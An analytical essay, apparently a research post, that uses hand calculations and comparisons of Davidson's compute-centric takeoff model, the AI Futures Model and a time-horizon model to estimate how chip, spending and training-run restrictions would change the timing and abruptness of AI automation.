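Let x be the share of the distance to full automation that is still left, so x falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help, progress has a constant speed of 1, and the last fraction f of the distance takes a time of f. With AI's help, the speed is 1/x. A small step of length dx then takes a time of x·dx. Adding up these steps over the last fraction f gives

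time with AI's help = f²/2

time without help / time with help = f / (f²/2) = 2/f

At the 20% mark, 80% of the distance is left, so f = 0.8 and the ratio is 2/0.8 = 2.5.

This treats the 20% mark as a fifth of the way along the line. In a footnote, Davidson calls the whole line the effective FLOP gap, although the gap normally starts at the 20% mark. Taking the footnote literally and entering f = 1 gives a ratio of 2.

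A speed of 1/x is a reasonable guess if the distance left, x, roughly matches the share of tasks left. When AI does 20% of research tasks, research goes at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. The simplified model gives 1.25 and 1.67.

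Now suppose that the last 80% of the distance is the best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs). At 0.4 OOMs a year, crossing it takes 10 years without AI's help and 4 years with it. If a restriction stops the growth of world spending on compute, about 0.3 OOMs a year remain, and the crossing takes 13.3 years without help and 5.3 years with it. The restriction therefore adds 1.3 years to the transition, compared with 3.3 years if AI didn't help. The added time is spread unevenly (hand calculations):

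| Part of the transition | Years at 0.4 OOMs a year | Years at 0.3 OOMs a year | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Second OOM | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Third OOM | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Fourth OOM | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Whole transition | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Three quarters of the added time comes in the first two OOMs. The last OOM, when AI systems are most like AGI, takes only about a month longer, so there is little extra time for safety research on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

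Progress may accelerate even more towards the end of the transition in the full simulation than in the simplified model. In the simplified model, progress is about 2.2 times as fast one year before full automation as it is five years before. In the main Monte Carlo, the median doubling time of software falls from 2.4 years to 0.2 years over the same period, a twelvefold speed-up (hand calculations). The comparison is loose, because each Monte Carlo median is calculated separately and many runs haven't reached the 20% mark five years before full automation. Still, the simplified model is probably a better guide to how long the transition lasts than to how much progress accelerates during it.

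### When only software can speed up

The factor of 2.5 doesn't apply to a restriction that freezes hardware. With software improving at 0.135 OOMs a year, crossing four OOMs takes about 30 years without AI's help. Dividing by 2.5 gives 12 years, which is probably too short (both figures are hand calculations).

The simplified model multiplies all growth by 1/x, including growth in spending and in FLOP/$. If hardware is frozen, AI can still design better chips and make the economy richer, but neither makes the largest training run bigger.

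AI's help with algorithms also grows more slowly. In the simpler formula from the *Takeoff speeds report*, if the effective compute that runs AI grows by 100% a year, AI's contribution to software research overtakes the 25% growth of human spending when AI does a quarter of the tasks. On frozen chips, this compute grows only as fast as algorithms improve, which is 31% a year at first. By hand calculation, AI would then have to do about 80% of the tasks to overtake human spending, or about 55% counting the speed-up AI has already given to software.

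Algorithms would also have to improve far more than in an unrestricted transition. In an unrestricted transition at 0.4 OOMs a year, they supply about 1.35 of the four OOMs. With software returns (r) of 1.25, that takes a 12-fold increase in cumulative research, while supplying all four would take about a 1,600-fold increase (hand calculations). Algorithms might approach their ceiling before then, and researchers might run short of compute for experiments.

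Some of AI's help doesn't depend on growing compute, because people can move to other work as soon as AI takes over a task. So the transition should still be shorter than it would be without AI, but much of the acceleration would probably come late, after a long period of slow progress.

A milder restriction could let physical compute grow at its usual pace and only stop AI from speeding up that growth. In the simplified model, effective compute would then grow by 0.265 + 0.135/x OOMs a year, and the transition would take about 6 years instead of 4 (a hand calculation). This adds more time than stopping spending growth does. The restriction slows growth most near the end of the transition, when AI would otherwise be doing the most to improve chips and expand production.

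### Restrictions before and during the transition

The simplified model can also show how the timing of a restriction affects the transition. Suppose the largest run starts four OOMs below the 20% mark, and AI's help is too small to matter until that mark. A restriction that stops the growth of spending then has these effects (hand calculations, not runs of the FTM):

| When spending growth stops | Years to the 20% mark | Final transition | Total delay | Delay inside the transition |
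|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 4 years | none | none |
| Throughout | 13.3 | 5.3 years | 4.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Only before the 20% mark | 13.3 | 4 years | 3.3 years | none |
| Only after the 20% mark | 10 | 5.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If a restriction lasts throughout, a little under 30% of the delay it causes falls within the transition. Lifting it when AI can do 20% of cognitive work preserves most of the total delay, but people get no extra time with AI that can already do that much. If the restriction instead begins at that point, all of its delay falls within the transition, but the delay is much shorter because AI is already speeding up the remaining progress.

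The third row assumes that spending returns to its normal growth rate after the restriction, without catching up. It also leaves out a change in how the world reaches the 20% mark. Spending has grown less, so better algorithms have to make up the difference, and the largest run has only about a third of the physical compute it would otherwise have had (a hand calculation). If researchers have correspondingly fewer chips for experiments, software progress will be slower early in the transition, even though the restriction has ended.

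Hardware research could instead shorten the transition, because FLOP/$ takes years to respond to bigger research budgets. A restriction on chip purchases that doesn't limit these budgets gives FLOP/$ more time to respond before the transition starts.

Suppose the restriction moves the 20% mark from five years after wake-up to ten. By hand calculation, FLOP/$ would then be growing at about 59% a year instead of 42%, excluding AI's contribution, which would make the transition about seven months shorter. Holding down hardware research budgets as well would remove this effect.

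The result also depends on which tasks define the 20% mark. Davidson usually counts tasks in the whole economy, but Open Philanthropy's summary also reports transitions for hardware and software research alone. In the main Monte Carlo, the median transition takes 4.3 years for this research and 2.9 years for the whole economy.

Research may be much easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI may already do most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks across the economy. A restriction between these two points would come before the transition on the economy-wide measure but during it on the research measure.

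### Room to raise the training share

Limits on the number of chips and limits on training runs can have opposite effects on the length of the transition. The difference comes from the training share at the 20% mark. If the share is already at its maximum, training runs can grow only through more chips, better chips and better algorithms, but if it is still low, developers can also use more of the existing chips.

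The table gives the time needed to cross two gaps without AI's help. Apart from the last row, it uses Davidson's estimate that developers can raise the share tenfold every two years. All other growth adds 0.4 OOMs a year (hand calculations):

| Room in the training share at the 20% mark | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 OOM | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
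| 2 OOMs | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| 2 OOMs, if developers can use them in one year | 10 months | 5 years |

A limit on chip supply delays the 20% mark, which gives developers more time to raise the training share to its maximum before the transition starts. The share then tends to have less room to grow during the transition, which makes the transition longer. Slower growth of compute and the shortage of chips for experiments also lengthen it.

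A limit on training runs leaves more room for the largest run to grow, because it holds down that run's share of the world's chips while chip production continues. If the limit stays in place, developers can't use this room, and the transition gets longer. If the limit lapses at the 20% mark, or a powerful developer starts ignoring it, the largest run can grow very quickly.

For example, suppose a law keeps the largest run 100 times smaller than it would have been and ends at the 20% mark. At 0.4 OOMs a year, the mark comes five years late. But when the law ends, the largest run can immediately grow by two of the four OOMs between the mark and full automation, so the transition takes 5 years instead of 10. Full automation comes on the same date as it would have without the law. These hand calculations leave out AI's help with research. With that help, the numbers would change, and the law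 would probably delay full automation somewhat, because AI that can speed up research would arrive later.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that such a jump might happen if a large developer made a deal with TSMC or the chip designer NVIDIA to buy most of its output for a year, then did a training run 100 times bigger than any before it. If the gap were two OOMs or less, this could take AI across most or all of it. He thinks growth that fast is conceivable, but his central estimate is much slower because spreading a training run over many more chips is a hard engineering problem.

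Davidson concludes that one sure way to avoid the jump is to make training runs bigger before AI becomes very capable, which leaves no room for it at the 20% mark. He doesn't say that developers should do this, since bigger runs could also trigger wake-up, bring AGI forward by many years and leave less time for safety work. A government that had already limited training runs could instead keep the limit through the transition and raise it gradually. For instance, raising the maximum share tenfold every five years would add only 0.2 OOMs a year to the growth of the largest run (a hand calculation).

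One case in which Davidson expects a fast takeoff is when AGI is easy to develop, and the situation after a limit on training runs lapsed would be similar. If AGI is easy to develop, the effective FLOP gap has to be small, because it can't exceed the distance from today's largest run to AGI. Developers would also reach the 20% mark while using only a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

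*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 25% probability to a transition of less than a year. That would rise to about 40% if the median AGI requirement were 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. A compute limit that lapsed would also leave the training share low, but it wouldn't narrow the gap as a lower requirement does, so it should shorten the transition less.

This also means that later AGI won't always come with a slower transition. The two often go together in Davidson's results because both happen when AGI is harder to develop. A limit on training runs can delay AGI without making it any harder to develop, and then leave developers with plenty of unused chips.

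### Why a wider gap is different from scarcer compute

Davidson finds that a slower takeoff brings AGI forward if the AGI training requirement stays the same. In that case, takeoff is slower because the effective FLOP gap is wider, which lets AI start helping with research earlier. The finding doesn't imply that a restriction which lengthens the transition will make full automation come sooner.

The simplified model reproduces the changes Davidson found when he tried this in the full model. The example assumes that the largest run is eight OOMs short of the AGI requirement and that effective compute grows at 0.4 OOMs a year before AI helps. With a gap of four OOMs, the 20% mark comes after 10 years and the transition takes 4, so full automation comes after 14 years. With a gap of two OOMs, the mark comes after 15 years and the transition takes 2, so full automation comes after 17 (hand calculations).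 The smaller gap shortens the transition by two years and delays full automation by three. The exact match with Davidson's result is partly luck, because the simplified model leaves out so much.

A compute restriction slows the growth of training runs but doesn't change the gap. If growth falls to 0.3 OOMs a year and the gap stays at four OOMs, the 20% mark comes after 13.3 years, the transition takes 5.3 years, and full automation comes after 18.7 years (a hand calculation). In this case, full automation comes later and the transition takes longer.

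The size of the gap affects how much time a restriction adds to the transition. By hand calculation, stopping the growth of spending adds about four months if the gap is one OOM and about two years and eight months if it is eight OOMs. So the people who most expect an abrupt transition, because they think the gap is narrow, should expect this kind of restriction to add the least time.

A strict restriction could also make possible a combination that Davidson considers unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he argues that three beliefs are hard to hold together:

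- AI systems short of AGI will be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
- AGI isn't extremely hard to train.
- Decades will pass between those systems and AGI.

He argues that such valuable systems would attract huge investment and speed up research, so training runs would grow fast enough to reach AGI within about ten years. When he experimented with the FTM, he found it hard to get a transition of more than ten years unless AGI required at least 1e38 FLOP. But this depends on investors being able to turn money into bigger training runs. If a law prevents this, the transition could last more than ten years even with his best-guess requirement of 1e36 FLOP, as in the frozen-hardware case, where it lasts 12 years or probably more.

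### Runs that don't finish by 2100

Applying a restriction to the Monte Carlo could shorten the reported median transition even if it lengthens the transition in every run. The published transition lengths cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. A restriction can push slow runs, which tend to have long transitions, past that date, and excluding them lowers the median.

In this invented example, the restriction makes all five transitions 20% longer:

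| Run | Full automation without restriction | Transition without restriction | Full automation with restriction | Transition with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 1 year | 2037 | 1.2 years |
| B | 2045 | 3 years | 2049 | 3.6 years |
| C | 2060 | 5 years | 2070 | 6 years |
| D | 2080 | 10 years | 2104 | 12 years, not counted |
| E | 2095 | 20 years | 2130 | 24 years, not counted |
| Median of the counted runs | | 5 years | | 3.6 years |

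Without the restriction, the median is run C's 5 years. With it, only runs A, B and C count, so the median is run B's 3.6 years. A reader who compared the two medians would conclude that the restriction had made the transition more abrupt.

The published results give a rough idea of how large this error could be. In the main Monte Carlo, a fifth of the runs reach full automation after 2070 or not at all, and at least a tenth don't reach it before 2100. A restriction that delayed the slow runs by 30 years would leave about 20% of all runs unfinished by 2100. If the runs that newly dropped out all had transitions longer than the median, the median would fall from 2.9 years to about 2.5, even though no individual transition had changed. This is a hand calculation that interpolates between the published percentiles. The effect is modest, but it could hide a real lengthening of a few months.

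Comparing each draw with its own restricted version, and using only draws that finish in both cases, avoids this error. In the invented example, the median for runs A, B and C correctly rises from 3 years to 3.6. But this comparison leaves out the slowest runs, where the restriction adds the most time. Extending the simulation beyond 2100 would recover some of them. The problem is smaller in the Monte Carlo with the lower AGI requirement, because at least 90% of its runs reach full automation before 2055.

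### What happens after AGI

Davidson expects even faster progress after AGI. His best guess is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks, would follow within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. One reason is that he sees about a 65% chance that software progress on existing chips would accelerate temporarily, until algorithms approached their limits.

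The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the condition for acceleration with an example. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. Algorithms then become 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AGIs. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but if r is above 1, the number of AGIs has more than doubled, so they finish in less than a year.

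If r is 1.25, the second doubling of research takes about 10 months and the third about 8.5. If r is 0.8, the second takes almost 14 months and the third almost 16, so progress slows down. These hand calculations hold the number of AGIs fixed during each doubling.

The number of chips doesn't affect whether progress accelerates in this example, so a chip cap alone wouldn't prevent the acceleration if r is above 1 and researchers need little compute for experiments. A developer a few months ahead could still gain a large lead in capabilities without waiting for new chips.

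A cap could make the acceleration start more slowly, especially if AGI is easy to train. Davidson gives an example in which, by the time AGI arrives, doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes 4 million researcher-years. If developers trained AGI with 1e32 effective FLOP over four months, a tenth of the compute from that run could operate about 100 million AGIs. Dividing the researcher-years by the number of AGIs gives about two weeks for the first doubling, although Davidson puts it at about a month. With 1% of those chips, the first doubling would take about four years.

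If AGI took 1e36 effective FLOP instead, 1% of the chips would still run about 10 billion AGIs (hand calculations), so a shortage of AI researchers would hardly matter.

Compute for experiments and training would probably become the bottleneck. Davidson mentions two possible obstacles, experiments that need a lot of compute and having to repeat training runs that take months, but he still expects superintelligence within a year. A chip cap would make both obstacles worse. It would also matter far more if r were below 1, because software progress would then slow unless physical compute kept growing.

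A chip cap after AGI would most clearly affect hardware. Davidson expects physical compute to be growing very rapidly by then, with AI designing chips, raising the output of factories and helping to build new ones. Hardware research easily passes his test for acceleration, which requires a value above 1, since multiplying r of about 5 by the 70% of the work that doesn't depend on machinery gives 3.5. But new chip designs can't run any AI until someone manufactures them, and a cap on total computing power would prevent the stock of compute from growing.

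Earlier restrictions would affect this period too. If a limit on chip supply left developers with a tenth of the physical compute when they reached AGI, their algorithms would have to be ten times as efficient as in an unrestricted world. They would already have used up an extra order of magnitude of the possible software improvements and would have fewer chips for experiments, so further progress would probably be slower.

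A limit on training runs would leave many more chips outside the largest run. If that run used 0.1% of the world's AI compute instead of 10%, the world's chips could run 100 times as many AGIs for a training run of the same size (a hand calculation). Unless the law also limited the use of those chips, progress after AGI could be faster than with no restriction at all.

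## Checking the result against models that treat compute cuts differently

The FTM multiplies the physical compute in the largest training run by the quality of the algorithms at that moment. This works reasonably well when training runs grow from year to year, but less well when compute falls suddenly. Suppose a treaty takes away nine tenths of an AI company's chips overnight. The company still has the models it trained before the treaty, and it can go on training them and use them for research, so its AI improves more slowly but doesn't get worse.

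### Training as a stock or a flow

A model of AI progress can treat training compute as a stock, meaning all the compute that developers have ever spent on training, and multiply this stock by the efficiency of current algorithms. Such a model has two ways to represent the tenfold cut, and neither is right:

- It can shrink the stock to a tenth. Effective compute then falls by an OOM at once, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to train it again on the smaller budget. This overstates the slowdown.
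- It can keep the stock and let it grow at a tenth of the previous rate. But every new algorithm then multiplies the whole stock, including compute spent years before anyone thought of the algorithm. Progress continues at roughly the speed of software, which supplies most of the total speed anyway. This understates the slowdown.

The alternative is to apply each algorithm only to the training that comes after it:

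effective compute added per year = training compute per year × efficiency of current algorithms

Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of effective compute, adds another 100 this year, and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms every year. Its effective compute then doubles every year. After a tenfold cut in compute, it adds only 10 units in the first year, a gain of 10%. If its algorithms keep improving as before, it adds 20 units to 110 in the second year (18%) and 40 to 130 in the third (31%). So growth drops to a tenth of its old rate and then climbs back towards the rate at which its algorithms improve. In reality it wouldn't climb back all the way, because the company would also have fewer chips for experiments and for running AIs that do research, so its algorithms would improve more slowly.

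*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo helped develop. The model forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how soon superintelligence will follow. A version of the model that uses the equation above gives a median slowdown of about 6 times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. With the other inputs at their medians, the slowdown is between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of how capable AI is when the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the median is about 5. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now. Another important input is how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.

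The sixfold figure compares a company whose compute falls tenfold and then stays constant with one whose compute stays constant throughout. If the second company needs two years to get from one milestone to the next, the first needs about twelve. Neither company's compute grows, so the figure isn't a delay in the sense used for the FTM. Ending compute growth slows progress by itself, and the sixfold slowdown comes on top of that.

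The equation also treats AI development as one continuous training run that never starts over, so it probably somewhat underestimates the slowdown for the company with fewer chips. Some new capabilities may require a different architecture and training from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the compute.

### How the objection applies to the FTM

Davidson calculates the FTM's largest training run from current spending, not from a stock of past training compute. A smaller budget therefore shrinks the run, and the FTM avoids the error of upgrading old training without using more compute. But it can wrongly downgrade AI that has already been trained. If the world's compute fell tenfold in one timestep, the largest run would shrink tenfold in the same timestep, and the model would base AI's capabilities on that smaller run.

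Following those steps literally would make AI lose abilities. If tasks are spread evenly over the four OOMs between 20% and full automation, the share of cognitive tasks AI can do would drop from, for example, 60% to 40% (a hand calculation). Anyone who adds a sudden cut to the code should check whether the automation curve falls. If it does, the simplest fix is to hold the automated share at the highest level reached so far.

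That repair doesn't remove the whole difference. Let N be the slowdown at a given level of effective compute, and let k be the factor by which the cut reduces the research done in a year. When training is a flow, N follows from three steps:

1. At the same effective compute, the company with a tenth of the chips grows N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10/N times as good as the other company's.
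2. Better algorithms are harder to improve. Under the FTM's rule for software returns (r), each further doubling takes (10/N)^(1/r) times as much research.
3. The company also does k times less research a year, so N = k × (10/N)^(1/r).

In the FTM, effective compute is just chips times algorithms. The algorithms must therefore be a full ten times as good, and N = k × 10^(1/r). With r at 1.25, the two approaches give these slowdowns (hand calculations, with no growth in compute or human research budgets):

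| Effect of the cut on yearly research | Slowdown with the FTM's formula | Slowdown with training as a flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 2.5 times less research | 16 times | 4.6 times |
| 4.5 times less research | 28 times | 6.4 times |

The 2.5 is the AI Futures Model's estimate for current conditions. The 4.5 applies when compute for experiments is the only bottleneck, which is roughly the situation in that model after AI automates coding.

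For a sudden cut, the FTM's formula therefore gives a slowdown 2 to 4.5 times as large as the flow equation does. A footnote in Davidson's full report indicates that the simulation leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments. If so, its slowdown would be the 6.3 in the first row, which is close to the AI Futures Model's figure only because two errors offset each other.

For restrictions that only slow the growth of compute, the choice of equation matters much less. The flow equation still counts old training, which reduces the effect a little. In the simple arithmetic with fixed growth rates, stopping the growth of spending delays full automation by about three years over four OOMs, and the flow equation shortens that delay by about five months. If software is the only thing that can improve, the flow equation shortens a 20-year delay by about three and a half years (hand calculations).

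### Stopping growth instead of cutting compute

The AI Futures Model can also simulate a freeze and compare it with continued growth, which is much closer to the delay measured for the FTM. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI fully automates coding in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. Stopping the growth of compute for training and experiments has these effects:

| When growth stops | AI fully automates coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
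|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Starting the freeze two years earlier delays the first milestone by about nine years instead of one. The missing compute builds up gradually, so a freeze that begins shortly before a milestone has removed little compute by the time AI reaches it, but affects later progress far more. In the 2029 case, nearly three quarters of the total delay to superintelligence comes after AI has automated coding (calculated by hand).

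Rough arithmetic explains the size of the 2027 result. Compute for experiments supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort, and without that growth, software improves at about half its normal speed on average over roughly the next twelve years. Training compute has also stopped growing, which leaves overall progress at about a quarter of its normal speed. This roughly agrees with a simple hand calculation for the FTM, in which freezing all physical compute leaves about a third of the normal speed, without counting the damage to research.

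The models use different milestones, though. Automating all coding is narrower than automating all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence comes after full automation. The AI Futures Model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. A freeze would waste that help, so the model probably understates how much the freeze slows the later stage.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also reports that the FTM itself, with newer data on compute and algorithms, gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If AGI arrives that early, a freeze in 2029 might come too late to delay it.

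### If algorithms depend only on compute

In the FTM, algorithms can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips because people and AI systems keep doing research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper forecasts METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

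Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve according to how much compute goes into experiments, with ideas getting harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithms grow at a constant multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

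growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective training compute rises 1%, and λ/β is how many percentage points algorithmic efficiency grows for each percentage point of growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. By a hand calculation from these values, ten times more compute eventually makes the time horizon nearly eight times longer.

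The equation implies that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, and that stopping compute growth stops progress. In the FTM, algorithms would keep improving. The two models differ slightly less if the equation also counts researchers as an input. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%. If compute stopped growing while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon would still double, but only about every five years, by a hand calculation from the same numbers.

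The evidence for a constant γ comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. Once each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level, a single slope on a logarithmic scale explains 91% of the remaining variation across all 30 data points. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute raises this to 95%. The curve levels off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also covers only how training compute affects the time horizon, not whether developing algorithms requires ever more compute for experiments.

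The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. Compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

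These delays come from slower growth in investment, but a legal spending limit with the same path would have the same effect in the model. The delays also depend on the starting trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a more recent doubling time of about four months. If AI reached one-month tasks before 2028 at that pace, a slowdown starting in 2028 wouldn't delay that milestone.

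The main question is whether AI researchers could keep speeding up algorithmic progress on a fixed amount of compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume they could not, and say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the acceleration. Someone who accepts this objection would consider the FTM's delays from chip limits too short, while someone who rejects it would consider the seven-year delay too long.

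### Which improvements are left for the final sprint

A simpler model from the debate over pausing AI estimates how fast progress gets at its peak, after AI has automated more than 90% of cognitive work. It adds up the OOMs from spending, hardware and algorithms, and the final sprint begins when the total reaches 36, matching the FTM's requirement of 1e36. If fewer of those OOMs came from spending, more must have come from algorithms and hardware, which leaves fewer improvements for AI to find later.

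Algorithms matter most here, because AI can use up the remaining software improvements faster than it can build factories. Tripling the rate at which developers scale up spending before the sprint raises the sprint's peak speed from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year. Bigger training runs also leave developers with more chips for running AI researchers, and including this effect raises the peak from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. The constants behind these numbers are guesses, so the results only show the direction of the effect.

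The model suggests that limiting investment slows the sprint. A pause that mainly stops work on algorithms speeds it up, because it leaves for later the improvements that AI can exploit fastest. If spending would reach its maximum before the sprint anyway, slowing its early growth does not change the peak.

The FTM seems to behave similarly. In a test with the playground, making the fraction of world output spent on compute grow faster, both before and after wake-up, increased the maximum speed. This is weak support, because many mechanisms in the FTM could produce the same result. The simpler model also treats the possible increase in spending as a fixed amount, although the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing, so it doesn't capture the jump that can follow when a limit on training runs lapses.

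### Investment, data and multiplication

Davidson calls it a significant weakness that investment in the FTM doesn't respond to profits. He describes a possible world in which AI companies capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up. A law limiting training runs to $10 billion would cause no delay in that world, but the FTM would still show one because spending keeps growing in its unrestricted simulation. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment does respond to returns, although Greenblatt notes that GATE doesn't seem to separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and running AI.

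He also considers the lack of data in the model a significant limitation. If developers run short of useful data, extra chips help them less and losing chips slows them less, so a restriction would cause a shorter delay. But developers can also use chips to generate training data, so a restriction would slow the supply of data too. The AI Futures Model doesn't show which effect is larger, because it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. One of its developers guesses that modelling data properly would make his dates somewhat later.

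A commenter asked Davidson whether research spending predicts technological progress well enough to base a forecast on it. He answered that he knows of no better general method, and that he gave research returns a wide range in the Monte Carlo because the historical relationship might break down. He also said that the FTM's rule agrees with a plain extrapolation of past trends when research inputs grow at their historical rate. If inputs grow faster or slower than that, the rule predicts correspondingly faster or slower progress than the trend. So a restriction that holds research near its historical growth makes the forecast easier to trust, which a tenfold cut does not, because the restricted run then depends less on conditions nobody has observed.

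The remaining objection is the one in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that better algorithms help more in larger training runs, so hardware and software don't simply multiply. It rests on how the errors of LSTMs and transformers fall with more compute:

- The part of the error that falls with compute does so with the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Both approach the same minimum.
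- The two curves cross at about 3.5e18 FLOP.
- Above that point, an LSTM needs more compute to match a transformer. Measured in multiples of 3.5e18 FLOP, its compute must equal the transformer's raised to the power 0.197/0.167, or 1.18.

By this rule, the transformer's advantage is a factor of about 10 in a run of 1e24 FLOP and about 1,400 in a run of 1e36 (hand calculations). The reviewer thinks a change of this importance might come every five to ten years. Three such changes before AGI could make the FTM underestimate the gain from algorithms by a factor of several million.

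If so, the unrestricted run should reach full automation earlier than the FTM predicts. With three such changes, a tenfold cut in training compute would reduce effective compute about 35-fold, assuming the effects multiply (a hand calculation). At 0.4 OOMs a year, making up the loss beyond tenfold would take about another 16 months.

The reviewer finds some support in measurements of algorithmic progress, which tend to show faster improvement on harder tasks, though one data set doesn't show this clearly. The case for three more changes like the transformer is much weaker than the case for the transformer itself.

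The results below use different comparison runs. A slowdown relative to constant compute isn't comparable with a delay relative to growing compute.

| Model | Change simulated | Comparison run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTM, simple arithmetic without AI's help | World spending on compute stops growing with eight OOMs to go | Spending keeps growing | Full automation about 6 years later |
| FTM's formula, hand calculation | Compute falls tenfold, then stays constant | Compute stays constant | 6 to 28 times slower |
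| AI Futures Model with training as a flow | Compute falls tenfold, then stays constant | Compute stays constant | About 6 times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Compute stops growing in 2027 | Compute keeps growing | AI automates coding in 2039 instead of 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Compute stops growing in 2029 | Compute keeps growing | AI automates coding about a year later; superintelligence takes 4 more years instead of 1.33 |
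| Time horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues | Compute grows more slowly from about 2028 | Growth of 2018 to 2025 continues | One-month tasks 4 years later at 50% reliability and 7 years later at 80% |
| Simpler model from the pause debate | Developers scale up spending three times faster, the reverse of a restriction | Normal scaling | Peak speed of 52 OOMs a year instead of 24 |
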